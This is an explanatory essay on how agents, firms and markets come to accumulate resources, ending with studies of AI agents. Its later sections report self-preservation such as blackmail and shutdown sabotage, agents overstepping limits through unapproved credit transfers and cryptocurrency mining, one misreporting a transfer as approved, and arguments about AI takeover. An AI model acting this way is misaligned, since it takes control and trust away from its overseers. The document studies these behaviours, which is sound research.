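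*Econophysics Through Computation* (2020) calls such total concentration unrealistic, but reports that the model fits real data very well once a government taxes wealth and shares out the proceeds. Suppose average wealth is £100, and after every toss each person pays 1% of their wealth in tax and gets £1 back. For someone who always trades with richer people, the £1 typically makes up for what she loses in trading and tax once her wealth falls to about £33.

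A good fit doesn't show that real fortunes arise by chance, since real trades usually benefit both sides and most people earn wages. Some versions of the model, including the one in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016), bias the coin towards the richer party, which concentrates wealth further. Rich people may well have such an advantage, because they can pay for advice and wait for a good price. The model shows that wealth can concentrate without anyone seeking that outcome, although many people in actual economies do seek it.

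### Values that competition removes

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) makes a weaker but more useful claim than Land's. Moloch is the demon that stands for modern civilisation in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander imagines the economy as an agent to show how little it resembles one, and doesn't think it has a mind.

Alexander argues that when people compete for one thing, some will find they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest have to follow or disappear. In the end, everyone is in about the same relative position as before, but without what they sacrificed.

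In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. As they multiply, food runs short, and a group that gives up art to search for food survives better. If the two groups start out equal in size and the artists leave 5% fewer surviving young in each generation, the artists make up 7% of the population after 50 generations.

A value disappears in this way only if it puts its holder at a disadvantage. Art that attracted mates might survive on the island. Alexander lists four things that have protected other values so far: spare resources, physical limits such as a worker's need for sleep, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws, customs and agreements. He fears that technology will weaken the first three and doubts that the fourth will be enough.

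*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. To test this with his example of fish farms on a polluted lake, suppose there are 100 farms. Each farm without a filter costs every farm, itself included, £1 a day, and a filter costs £3 a day. A selfish owner won't pay £3 to save £1, so every farm loses £100 a day when it could pay £3 for a clean lake. But an owner who values a neighbour's pound at 5p counts the benefit of a filter as £1 plus 99 × 5p, or £5.95, and buys one.

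A little kindness therefore changes what owners choose, but not which farms earn the most. A farm without a filter shares the cleaner water and still earns £3 a day more than a farm with one. If farms use their profits to expand, a few selfish owners can gradually take over the lake, unless the others agree on a rule and can enforce it.

### When an economy no longer needs people

Alexander also describes a coffee plantation under heavy competition. It can't let quality fall too far, because its customers would leave, and it can't cut wages too far, because its workers would. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to pay enough to keep its workers.

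In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can work without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending is about 70%, so most firms have to hire people and sell to them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Cultures need living people to spread their ideas, so a culture that ruins its members tends to die out.

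AI could remove this second reason and weaken the first:

1. Firms that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete firms that rely on people, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.
2. Governments raise their revenue from AI profits and use machines for policing, war and administration, so they depend less on their citizens' cooperation.
3. AI systems produce and pass on more and more of the culture, so ideas can spread even if they harm people.
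4. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, it gains leverage over citizens just as they lose leverage over it.

No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and each one may do what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are prosperous but have little influence, and a worse one, in which people can't afford land and energy because machines use them more profitably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that losing influence amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain it.

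*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital. Suppose ten people share an income of 100. They split 60 equally as wages, and the other 40 goes to the one person who owns all the capital. AI then doubles total income and eliminates wages. The owner's income rises from 46 to 200, and the other nine get nothing. People as a whole still receive all the income, so the danger in this case is that very few of them hold any power.

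Those few would have strong reasons to keep control. According to the same essay, they could reach agreements among themselves fairly easily and ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. The essay's guess is that a loss of power by everyone, despite well-aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Someone with a job who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives on dividends depends entirely on the state to enforce property rights. People also may not control income collected in their name. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but he has no say in how much. However, English kings lost that power through civil war and revolution, so the loss was obvious to them.

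*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also develops a version that its author finds more convincing. In this version, AI products are slightly misaligned, and people who deploy them freely gain on those who hold back, so cautious owners control a shrinking part of the economy, as in Alexander's island example. A comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. It would help anyone who wanted to change course, but an owner who expects to lose to bolder rivals may not want to.

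Whether people would resist in time is also disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise, and expectations can bring sudden change, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could disrupt society even before the most advanced systems arrive. If so, a smooth decline is less likely, but it remains unclear who would win the conflict.

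*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters will keep their influence once a government doesn't need them. They compare such a government to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes.

*Position* (2026) accepts that comparison and proposes that governments pass a "token tax" on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend a good deal of their oil money on their citizens, who have little say in how they are governed. Their experience is closer to the milder of Kulveit and colleagues' two outcomes.

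The process might also be less gradual than its name implies, which would leave less time to respond. In the formal model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that combine people and machines can replace the people little by little as AI improves. But if the economy is already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can put the all-human firms out of business at once. For example, if people make a product for £1.00 and the machines' cost falls from £1.01 to £0.99, every customer has a reason to switch.

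### Where a change of goals would make a difference

A single agent that gathers resources for a purpose may stop if it is given a different purpose. Changing the purpose works less well for a firm with competitors, and hardly at all for a market.

| | What produces accumulation | What limits it | Would changing someone's goals stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Resources serve its goal, and some grow if it leaves them unspent | A goal it can fully achieve, risk, impatience, storage and defence costs | Yes, if the new goal gives it little use for more |
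| Firm | Plans for profit or growth, and pressure from competitors | Owners who take out the profits, falling returns, the law | Partly, but a firm that stops investing may lose its customers to one that doesn't |
| Market | Reinvestment, selection among firms and traders, luck | Taxes, regulation, bankruptcies | Rarely, because others can replace anyone who drops out |
| System of states | Fear of attack, and conquest by the winners | Strong defences, alliances against the strongest, agreements that states can verify | Not if only one state changes, and perhaps not even if all do, unless each can tell that the others have |

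A system can move from one row to another. When Qin conquered the last of its Chinese rivals, a system of states became a single state with a ruler who could plan for all of it. If one firm bought up all its competitors, the industry would have a single board and budget, and the goals of the people who ran it would matter much more.

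## How means turn into ends

If a monopoly's owners want money for a particular purpose, such as building a hospital, they have a reason to stop expanding the business once they have enough. They lose that reason if they come to want money for its own sake.

Even a slight liking for a means can have this effect. In the earlier example of options worth between 0 and 1, an agent that gave up 0.02 for each extra option stopped at six, because a seventh would have added less than 0.02 to its prospects. Suppose the agent also likes each option for its own sake, including those it will never use.

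| Value of each option for its own sake | Number at which the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.015 | 13 |
| 0.02 or more | Never |

Such an agent may also refuse to use what it has gathered. If it values holding a coin at 3 and what the coin could buy at 2, it will keep the coin.

### Money, power and acquisition

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), explained how people acquire such likings. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People first want it for what it buys, then come to associate it with the pleasures it has brought them. Many eventually want to possess money more than to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thought much the same happens with power and fame, although these also give some pleasure directly.

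Mill didn't regard this as a defect. He thought people come to love virtue in the same way, after first valuing it for its good effects, and that life would be poor if they could enjoy only what they had wanted from the start. He objected to the love of money or power only when it does other people more harm than good.

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore accused Mill of contradicting himself. Mill held that people desire only happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, but he also called money a part of happiness. Moore objected that coins are neither pleasure nor the absence of pain. One could answer for Mill that a miser desires the pleasure of owning coins. If a thief secretly swapped his gold for painted lead, that miser would still have the pleasure he wants, while a miser who wants the gold itself would have lost it. Both will go on hoarding,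 so the dispute makes little difference to predictions about accumulation.

Mill also drew a more important distinction, between desire and habit. He noticed that people often keep doing things from habit after they stop desiring them. A retired shopkeeper who still saves string may do so only from habit. He can end up with as much string as someone who loves it, but he may stop when asked what the string is for.

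The sociologist Georg Simmel, in *Philosophy of money* (1900), explained why money is especially likely to become an end. A distant goal takes many steps, and people have to concentrate on the next one to do it well, so they stop thinking about the goal. Money is a step towards almost every goal. *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money* describes the resulting paradox that money is good for nothing in particular, yet people value it above particular goods because its possible uses add up to more than any one purchase.

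Part of this is sound reasoning. The trader took coins instead of a telescope because she didn't yet know what she would need. Once she knows, the cash is worth no more to her than the best thing she can do with it, now or later. If she has no future needs to provide for and still prefers to keep it, she wants it for itself. Simmel observed that spendthrifts, who part with money most easily, also depend on it most, so spending freely doesn't prove that someone wants money only for what it can buy.

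Max Weber claimed that a whole society could make this change. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), he described people for whom acquisition, once a way to meet material needs, had become "the ultimate purpose" of life. He contrasted them with a farm labourer who mowed two and a half acres a day at 1 mark per acre. When the rate rose to 1.25 marks, the labourer mowed only two acres, because that still earned him his usual 2.5 marks.

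Weber traced the new attitude to Calvinists, who took success at work as a sign that God had chosen them for salvation. They disapproved of spending the proceeds on pleasure, so they saved and reinvested them. Their descendants lost the religious reason but kept the habits, and by then competition left them little choice. In *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer, but that higher literacy could explain most of the gap. This is evidence against Weber's account of economic growth, but weaker evidence about whether people can come to treat acquisition as an end in itself.

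In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether people accumulate more than they can use. Participants spent five minutes listening to pleasant music, which they could interrupt with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They then had five minutes to eat what they had earned, and they knew they couldn't take any leftovers with them. Some earned a chocolate for every 20 bursts of noise, others for every 120. Those on the better rate earned about eleven chocolates on average and ate about four.

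Both groups listened to roughly the same amount of noise. Weber's labourer worked less when his pay rate went up because he had a target, while these participants seem to have worked until they were tired. Hsee and colleagues called this mindless accumulation. Participants accumulated less and were happier when the researchers prompted them to think about what they would do with their earnings, or limited how much they could earn.

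This fits Mill's account of habit better than his account of love, since people who wanted chocolates for their own sake would have had no reason to stop when reminded that they couldn't eat them all. But the experiment was short, the stakes were tiny, and some participants may have pressed the key because they had little else to do. In *When enough is not enough* (2020), Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues linked overearning to greed as a stable trait, which suggests that inattention isn't the whole explanation.

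### An agent that collected too many keys

Mill's process doesn't require conscious association of ideas. Training can do something similar to a program rewarded only for the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened but none for collecting keys, and opening a chest used up a key.

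During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. With five keys and ten chests, an agent can open at most five chests, so every key is worth having. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

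The agent's training discounted later rewards, so a detour made the next chest worth less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a 50-step detour reduces the chest's value by about 40%. The agent still navigated skilfully, but it used that skill to get the wrong thing.

We can predict this agent well by supposing that it wants keys, so it has that goal in the sense used so far. Internally, it may have only a rule to approach any key it sees. Langosco and colleagues claim only that key-collecting is a plausible description of its goal. They suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across keys more often than it opened chests, which made keys easier to learn from.

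*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with a means of defence. An agent gathers apples in a world with monsters and can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster and is used up. An agent trained in 25-step games learned to collect shields. In 200-step games, where the monsters eventually run out, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on games of that length. An agent trained in 100-step games, which had met situations without monsters, did almost as well as the one trained on 200.

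Training can therefore prevent the problem by including cases where the means is useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies such cases in mazes with keys and chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that likes keys for themselves behaves almost like one that wants only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the two usually behave differently, so training can correct the agent that likes keys. A few such cases may be enough. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the agent learned to pursue the coin much more reliably when only 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

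This remedy is hardest to apply to the most widely useful means. Designers can easily build a maze with too many keys, but they have much more trouble finding realistic tasks in which more money, information or computing power would be useless. An agent may therefore seldom have the experience that would teach it to stop seeking them.

### When the reward itself includes the means

Designers sometimes cause the problem by rewarding progress. In the 1990s, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to keep riding in circles, collecting the reward each time it approached the goal.

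*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small mistake can cause this. In its example, an agent starts at home, where it receives no reward. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of taking it to a workshop, where every step reduces its total reward by 1. From there, the agent can collect a large prize, which returns it home, or stay in the workshop indefinitely.

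Suppose the prize is 100 and one in 100 attempts to leave home succeeds. A full trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Then suppose the designer mistakenly attaches a reward of 5 to the workshop, because reaching it is a good sign.

| What the agent does | Reward per step as the designer wrote it | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making trips | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays in the workshop | 5 | −1 |

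The agent stays in the workshop and gets the worst possible result. It would stay there for any mistaken reward above 0.99, which is less than 1% of the prize. Such a small error does so much harm because the agent can reach the prize only rarely but can collect the mistaken reward for the means as often as it likes.

A system that learns its reward function from people's choices can also mistake means for ends. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common training method shows people short clips of behaviour, asks which they prefer, and assumes that they judge only what happens in the clips. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do, and the clips show single moves from the same starting point, the method learns to reward each situation for what is likely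 to follow from it, as if reaching that situation were itself the goal.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the temple game that Turner and Tadepalli also used, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Collecting the key would have ended the level and the agent's reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which an AI therapist learns to value a patient's small steps towards overcoming compulsive handwashing. It might keep prompting the same steps for ever, since a cured patient would leave. They also point out that an agent rewarded for steps towards being switched off would have a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

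Rewards for progress need not have this effect. A designer can assign a score to each situation and reward the agent only for changes in the score. Moving to the workshop then earns a bonus once, staying there earns no more, and going home takes the bonus away, so the agent gains nothing from a round trip. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to reward progress in this way without changing which plan is best.

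### Language models and hopeless bids for power

The same test is harder to run on a language model. If a model requests more computing power than its task needs, it may be treating computing power as an end in itself, but it may also have misjudged the task or imitated a cautious engineer.

Some arguments suggest that training could give models such wants. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewarding results strengthens reasoning that is good at getting results, and that such reasoning tends to lead to acquiring resources. This alone would make acquiring resources only an instrumental goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect something closer to a final goal, namely that a motive aimed directly at what training selects for needs no extra reasoning to produce the right behaviour. Suppose one agent has to work out in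 each task that information would help, and does so 95% of the time, while another simply likes information and looks for it every time. As long as information always helps, training favours the second agent.

A model may also copy goals that people first pursued as means and now pursue as ends. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a model first learns to imitate the many characters found in human writing, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Those characters include many misers and tyrants, so a model could learn to act like someone who loves power even if the model itself has never found power useful.

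*Misguided power-seeking* (Brad Taylor, 2026) argues that an AI might attempt a takeover even without a reasonable chance of success. Arguments about AI takeover usually describe a rational agent, which would wait for such a chance, but a model that likes power for its own sake may not. Taylor adds that models do very well at tasks with clear, checkable results, such as hacking, and worse at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. A model could therefore carry out a dangerous attack successfully as part of a plan that had no hope of working.

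A model that seeks control of a company's servers only as a step towards controlling the company will leave them alone if it sees that the larger plan would fail, while a model that values controlling servers for its own sake will take them anyway. However, the first model could make the same attack through poor judgement, since it may try a hopeless plan if it thinks the plan has a 20% chance of working. Taylor's warning is therefore more robust, because it doesn't depend entirely on means having become ends.

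Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking, and recommends more attention to option control, which limits what a model can do regardless of what it wants. How long the dangerous period lasts depends on how soon models become as good at judging plans as they are at hacking. Better judgement would prevent hopeless attempts to gain power but would not remove the preference for it, so a more capable model of the same kind might wait for a better opportunity.

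### Land's case that drives become the only goals

Nick Land, who equated capitalism with artificial intelligence, makes a far more general claim. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes him as saying that nature never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy [overgrowth] of an instrumental value". Land concludes that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence.

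The argument depends on selection. Hunger, curiosity and affection spread because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, and we now care about them for their own sake. Intelligence helps with nearly everything, so agents that put all their effort into becoming more intelligent should outcompete those that divert some of it to another goal. In the long run, the survivors will want intelligence and power for their own sake, which Land doesn't expect to be good for people.

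Even if Land is right about where values come from, that doesn't mean we should value whatever produced them. *Of Machines and Monkeys* replies that if nature sets us no higher purpose, we are free to choose our own, including human happiness. Land's claim about what will survive needs a different answer.

A planner can gather computing power without valuing it for its own sake. An agent that wants paperclips can spend a thousand years becoming more capable before it makes any, and during that time it behaves just like an agent that wants only capability. Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot favour one agent over the other while they behave the same way.

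Defenders of Land answer that keeping a separate goal slows an agent's growth. As its understanding of physics changes, the agent has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, and it has to protect that goal whenever it redesigns itself. Suppose this reduces its growth from 10% to 9.9% per period. If it starts with the same resources as a rival without a separate goal, the rival will have 71% of their combined resources after 1,000 periods and 99% after 5,000. But if remembering what a paperclip is takes a fixed amount of computing power, that amount becomes a negligible share of the agent's resources as it grows, and the rival's growth advantage almost disappears.

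Wanting a means for its own sake is also a handicap when the means stops being useful. The agent that chased surplus keys opened its chests later than an agent that wanted only chests would have. A firm whose owner values cash for its own sake may lose to one that invests it. Selection can turn means into ends when agents can't work out what is useful, but it favors these fixed desires much less when agents can plan well, as the agents Land writes about can.

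The competition might also end early if one agent defeats all its rivals and prevents new ones from arising. That agent could then keep whatever goal it had, however odd. Land's defenders reply that it would still have to repair itself, control its own copies and watch for threats, all of which require intelligence. But these tasks give the winner no reason to want intelligence for its own sake.

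How long one winner can last is a harder question. China's Qin dynasty fell about 15 years after conquering its last rivals. A machine that copied itself exactly might do better, but even a 0.1% chance of losing control each century would leave it only a 37% chance of keeping it for 100,000 years. An early victory can therefore postpone selection for a very long time but may not end it.

Humans are the clearest test of Land's theory, and they fit only half of it. Our values mostly grew out of things that helped our ancestors reproduce, but we haven't come to want reproduction above all else. Langosco and colleagues note that people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. They cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better on the true objective when they pursue a substitute for it. For example, an animal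 that evolved to enjoy food needs far less intelligence than one that has to calculate how each meal will affect its number of descendants.

Land's defenders point out that human goals have spread well beyond food and mating, to rockets and abstract mathematics. That shows intelligence can transform a goal, but people also build monasteries, care for strangers and use contraception, none of which is a step towards wanting only power or intelligence.

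Natural selection may still be adapting humans to modern contraception, which is only a few generations old. If 1% of couples have three surviving children each, the rest have two, and all children go on to have as many as their parents did, people from the larger families will make up 57% of the population after 12 generations. Children often don't copy their parents, which would slow this down or stop it. Even if it happened, it would spread a desire for children, not for intelligence.

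Land also argues that refusing greater intelligence to protect one's values is self-defeating. One reader, responding to *book review xenosystems*, quotes Land's example and finds him overconfident. In the example, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. If a wiser Gandhi with the same values would do twice as much good by his present standards, and one with different values would do none, he should take the pill only if the chance of a change is below 50%. He can't calculate that chance exactly, but he is still using reason if he refuses a gamble because he doesn't know the odds.

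## What AI agents have been observed to do

Land's forecast is hard to test because nobody can watch machines compete for thousands of generations. But AI agents now work for long periods with files, budgets and computers, so researchers can check whether they gather resources or keep options open without being asked.

### What would count as evidence

An agent that ends up with more resources than it started with is not enough. An observation supports instrumental convergence if it meets three conditions:

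- Nobody asked the agent to acquire the resource or keep the option open.
- The agent did so because this helped with something else it was trying to do.
- Agents with quite different goals did the same.

Suppose three AI agents, one for travel, one for coding and one for tutoring, each find $1,000 in an unused company account. If only the coding agent takes the money, to rent a server it needs, we learn something about one task. If all three take it, but leave it alone in a version of the test where the money can't buy anything useful, that looks like convergence. If researchers tell a model to take the money, the test shows only that the model can do so.

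Even unrequested behaviour that looks like self-preservation as a means to an end can have other causes, such as imitation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests, published by Anthropic in 2025, in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now thinks its model learned this behaviour mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). A model can continue a familiar story without working out what survival would help it achieve. It may also be playing the part that an obviously fictional scene seems to call for.

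Unclear instructions can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment, models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged a shutdown, but a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda traced much of this to ambiguity about what the models should do. Agents can also be drawn to objects that are usually useful but not needed for the current task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put a language model in a grid world where a key normally opens a door. The model reliably completed that task, but the key still influenced its route when there was no door to open.

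Finally, high rates can reflect how hard researchers looked. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies from its own audits because it deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models.

### Realistic tasks with little prompting

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports an experiment designed to reduce these problems. The agents worked at a command line in small simulated workplaces, where they could explore policy documents, logs and tools. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that did not appear in the prompt.

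In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, but it also has a tool that can move credits from another team, a transfer that requires the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent can submit a job from an account with more computing power, or disable the controls that are about to shut down its machine. For comparison, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included some shortcuts that are not on the usual lists of convergent goals, such as overriding a maintenance block to finish a software update.

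The study ran ten models three times on each task in each of eight conditions, for 168 runs per model and 1,680 in all. Automatic checks of the files and settings showed that the agent took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows the share for each condition. Some of the counts are calculated from the differences the study reports.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
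| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 | 1.9% |
| As baseline, but someone is watching | 6 | 2.9% |
| As baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with added existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 17 | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 | 0.5% |
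| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route doesn't work | 37 | 17.6% |

The two conditions with permission give the best evidence that agents took the shortcut because it was useful. The rules were equally lenient in both, yet agents used the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. A model that was merely acting out a story about a scheming machine, or that was drawn to any powerful tool it found, would have less reason to respond to whether the shortcut helped.

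Stressing how much success mattered had no visible effect, but this was a weak test of instrumental reasoning. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and −2 to breaking a rule. If the official route works 99% of the time, the shortcut adds at most 0.1 in expected value. Making success ten times as important raises this to 1, which is still too little to outweigh breaking the rule. Higher stakes should matter most when the official route doesn't work, but no condition combined higher stakes with a route that failed.

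Most agents gave up on the task rather than break the rules, and they did not take the shortcut in more than four fifths of runs even when the official route didn't work. Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while the other eight models together did so in 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. These models were recent when the study came out in May 2026, but companies have released stronger ones since.

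Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models, including one of the ten they had tested, review the records of all 86 cases. The review found that the agent really had taken a shortcut for the sake of its task in 83 of them. In 74 of those, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document that stated the limits. In the credits task, for example, GLM-5.1 scaled down services, found that it was still 500 credits short, and transferred 500 credits from another team. It wrote that the finance department would sort this out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

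Some agents then misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". This could have been deception or carelessness, and the study doesn't establish which. The researchers found only 11 clear cases of an agent suspecting a test in the 1,680 transcripts, though other agents may have suspected one without writing it down. In 10 of the 11 cases, the agent took no shortcut.

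A small follow-up suggests that the tendency is easy to weaken. On three tasks where the official route didn't work, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, stating the particular rule clearly, and letting them finish the task by reporting the obstacle with a tool. An agent strongly committed to reaching its goal by any means should have been harder to redirect. Even with these changes, Gemini 3 Flash still took shortcuts in at least a third of its runs, mostly in the credits task.

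The study meets the first two conditions for evidence of convergence but doesn't settle the third. Its seven tasks differ in both their goals and their shortcuts, so it doesn't show that agents with different goals seek the same resource. GLM-5.1 also moved exactly the number of credits it was short of and kept no reserve, although spare credits could have protected the team against another shortfall.

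The study compares finished models, so it can't show whether training for results made shortcuts more common. It does suggest that skill at finishing tasks is not enough to cause them. The ten models together completed 98.9% of valid runs when the official route worked, but their shortcut rates ranged from zero to 17%.

### What happened during training on checkable answers

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied the effect of training by testing the same model at several points along the way. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in areas such as maths and coding, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

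Before its training on checkable answers, the model had learned to imitate example answers, then to favour the better answer in each of many pairs. Alparslan and colleagues tested it after each of these earlier stages, at 13 points during the training on checkable answers, and at the end. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing well-behaved for strategic reasons, and deception. The model had no tools and only wrote what it would do. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour being tested, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

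| Stage | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Checkable answers, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Checkable answers, step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Checkable answers, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Checkable answers, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rate that rose early in training on checkable answers, then fell. The evidence that this training caused the rise is weak, because the rate was already 38.2% before the training began and stayed between 34% and 41% at the five points measured before step 200. The peak at step 200 may be partly luck, because it was the highest of many measurements and its margin of error runs from 34% to 58%.

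The evidence for the fall is stronger. Between the imitation stage and the final version, 13 scenarios switched from an instrumental answer to a harmless one, and only 3 switched the other way. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, with 17 switches to harmless answers and 7 to instrumental ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

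The evidence that the answers became less instrumental depends heavily on GPT-4o's scores. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers, and the two judges agreed 68.8% of the time on average. For the final version, they agreed on 88.2% of answers, which is exactly the share GPT-4o judged harmless. The average gap between their scores for that version was 0.224, which is also GPT-4o's average score. The same two matches appear at the imitation stage. These matches would occur if Gemini had scored nearly every answer zero, in which case its scores provide no independent evidence that the answers became less instrumental.

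The test also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Models trained on checkable answers often learn to write longer reasoning, so later versions may sometimes have reached the limit before describing a plan.

Some of the questions lead towards an instrumental answer. One is about how the model would handle sceptics at a climate conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". Such wording could raise all the rates, but it can't explain the fall by itself, because every version of the model got the same questions. The overall fall also remained when Alparslan and colleagues statistically removed a pattern in the scores linked to harmful wording.

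If the fall is real, it shows that training for results doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to describe such plans. It doesn't show that this training is safe in general. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a program that checks a maths answer gives little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. The convergence argument therefore gives no clear reason to expect more of either in that setting. The model may also have kept reasoning the same way but written less of it down.

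A better test would train two copies of a model on long tasks, one on tasks where extra money or computing power helped and the other on tasks where it didn't. If the first copy later took more resources without being asked, it would be hard to attribute the difference to science fiction, since both copies would have been trained on the same stories.

### Unrequested computing power and stolen answers

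Developers have seen an agent take resources during training. *Let It Flow (2025)* describes the training of ROME, a language model that learned to use tools and write software. During training, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, then found that the violations coincided with periods when the agent was running code. In some cases, the agent had used the graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do this, and its assigned tasks didn't require it.

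The mining looks more like accumulation than anything in *Instrumental Choices*, because the agent was turning computing power into money. It also met the first condition, since nobody had requested it. It is less clear that it met the second, because mining took up processors that could have helped with training and produced money that had no known use in the agent's tasks. *Let It Flow* calls such behaviour an instrumental side effect but doesn't identify a goal that the money would have served. The agent may have been trying out commands at random or copying code that is common online. Training may also have led it to value resources as ends in themselves, a possibility that Taylor raises for power. It is hard to choose between these explanations without knowing how often the agent mined and what it was working on each time.

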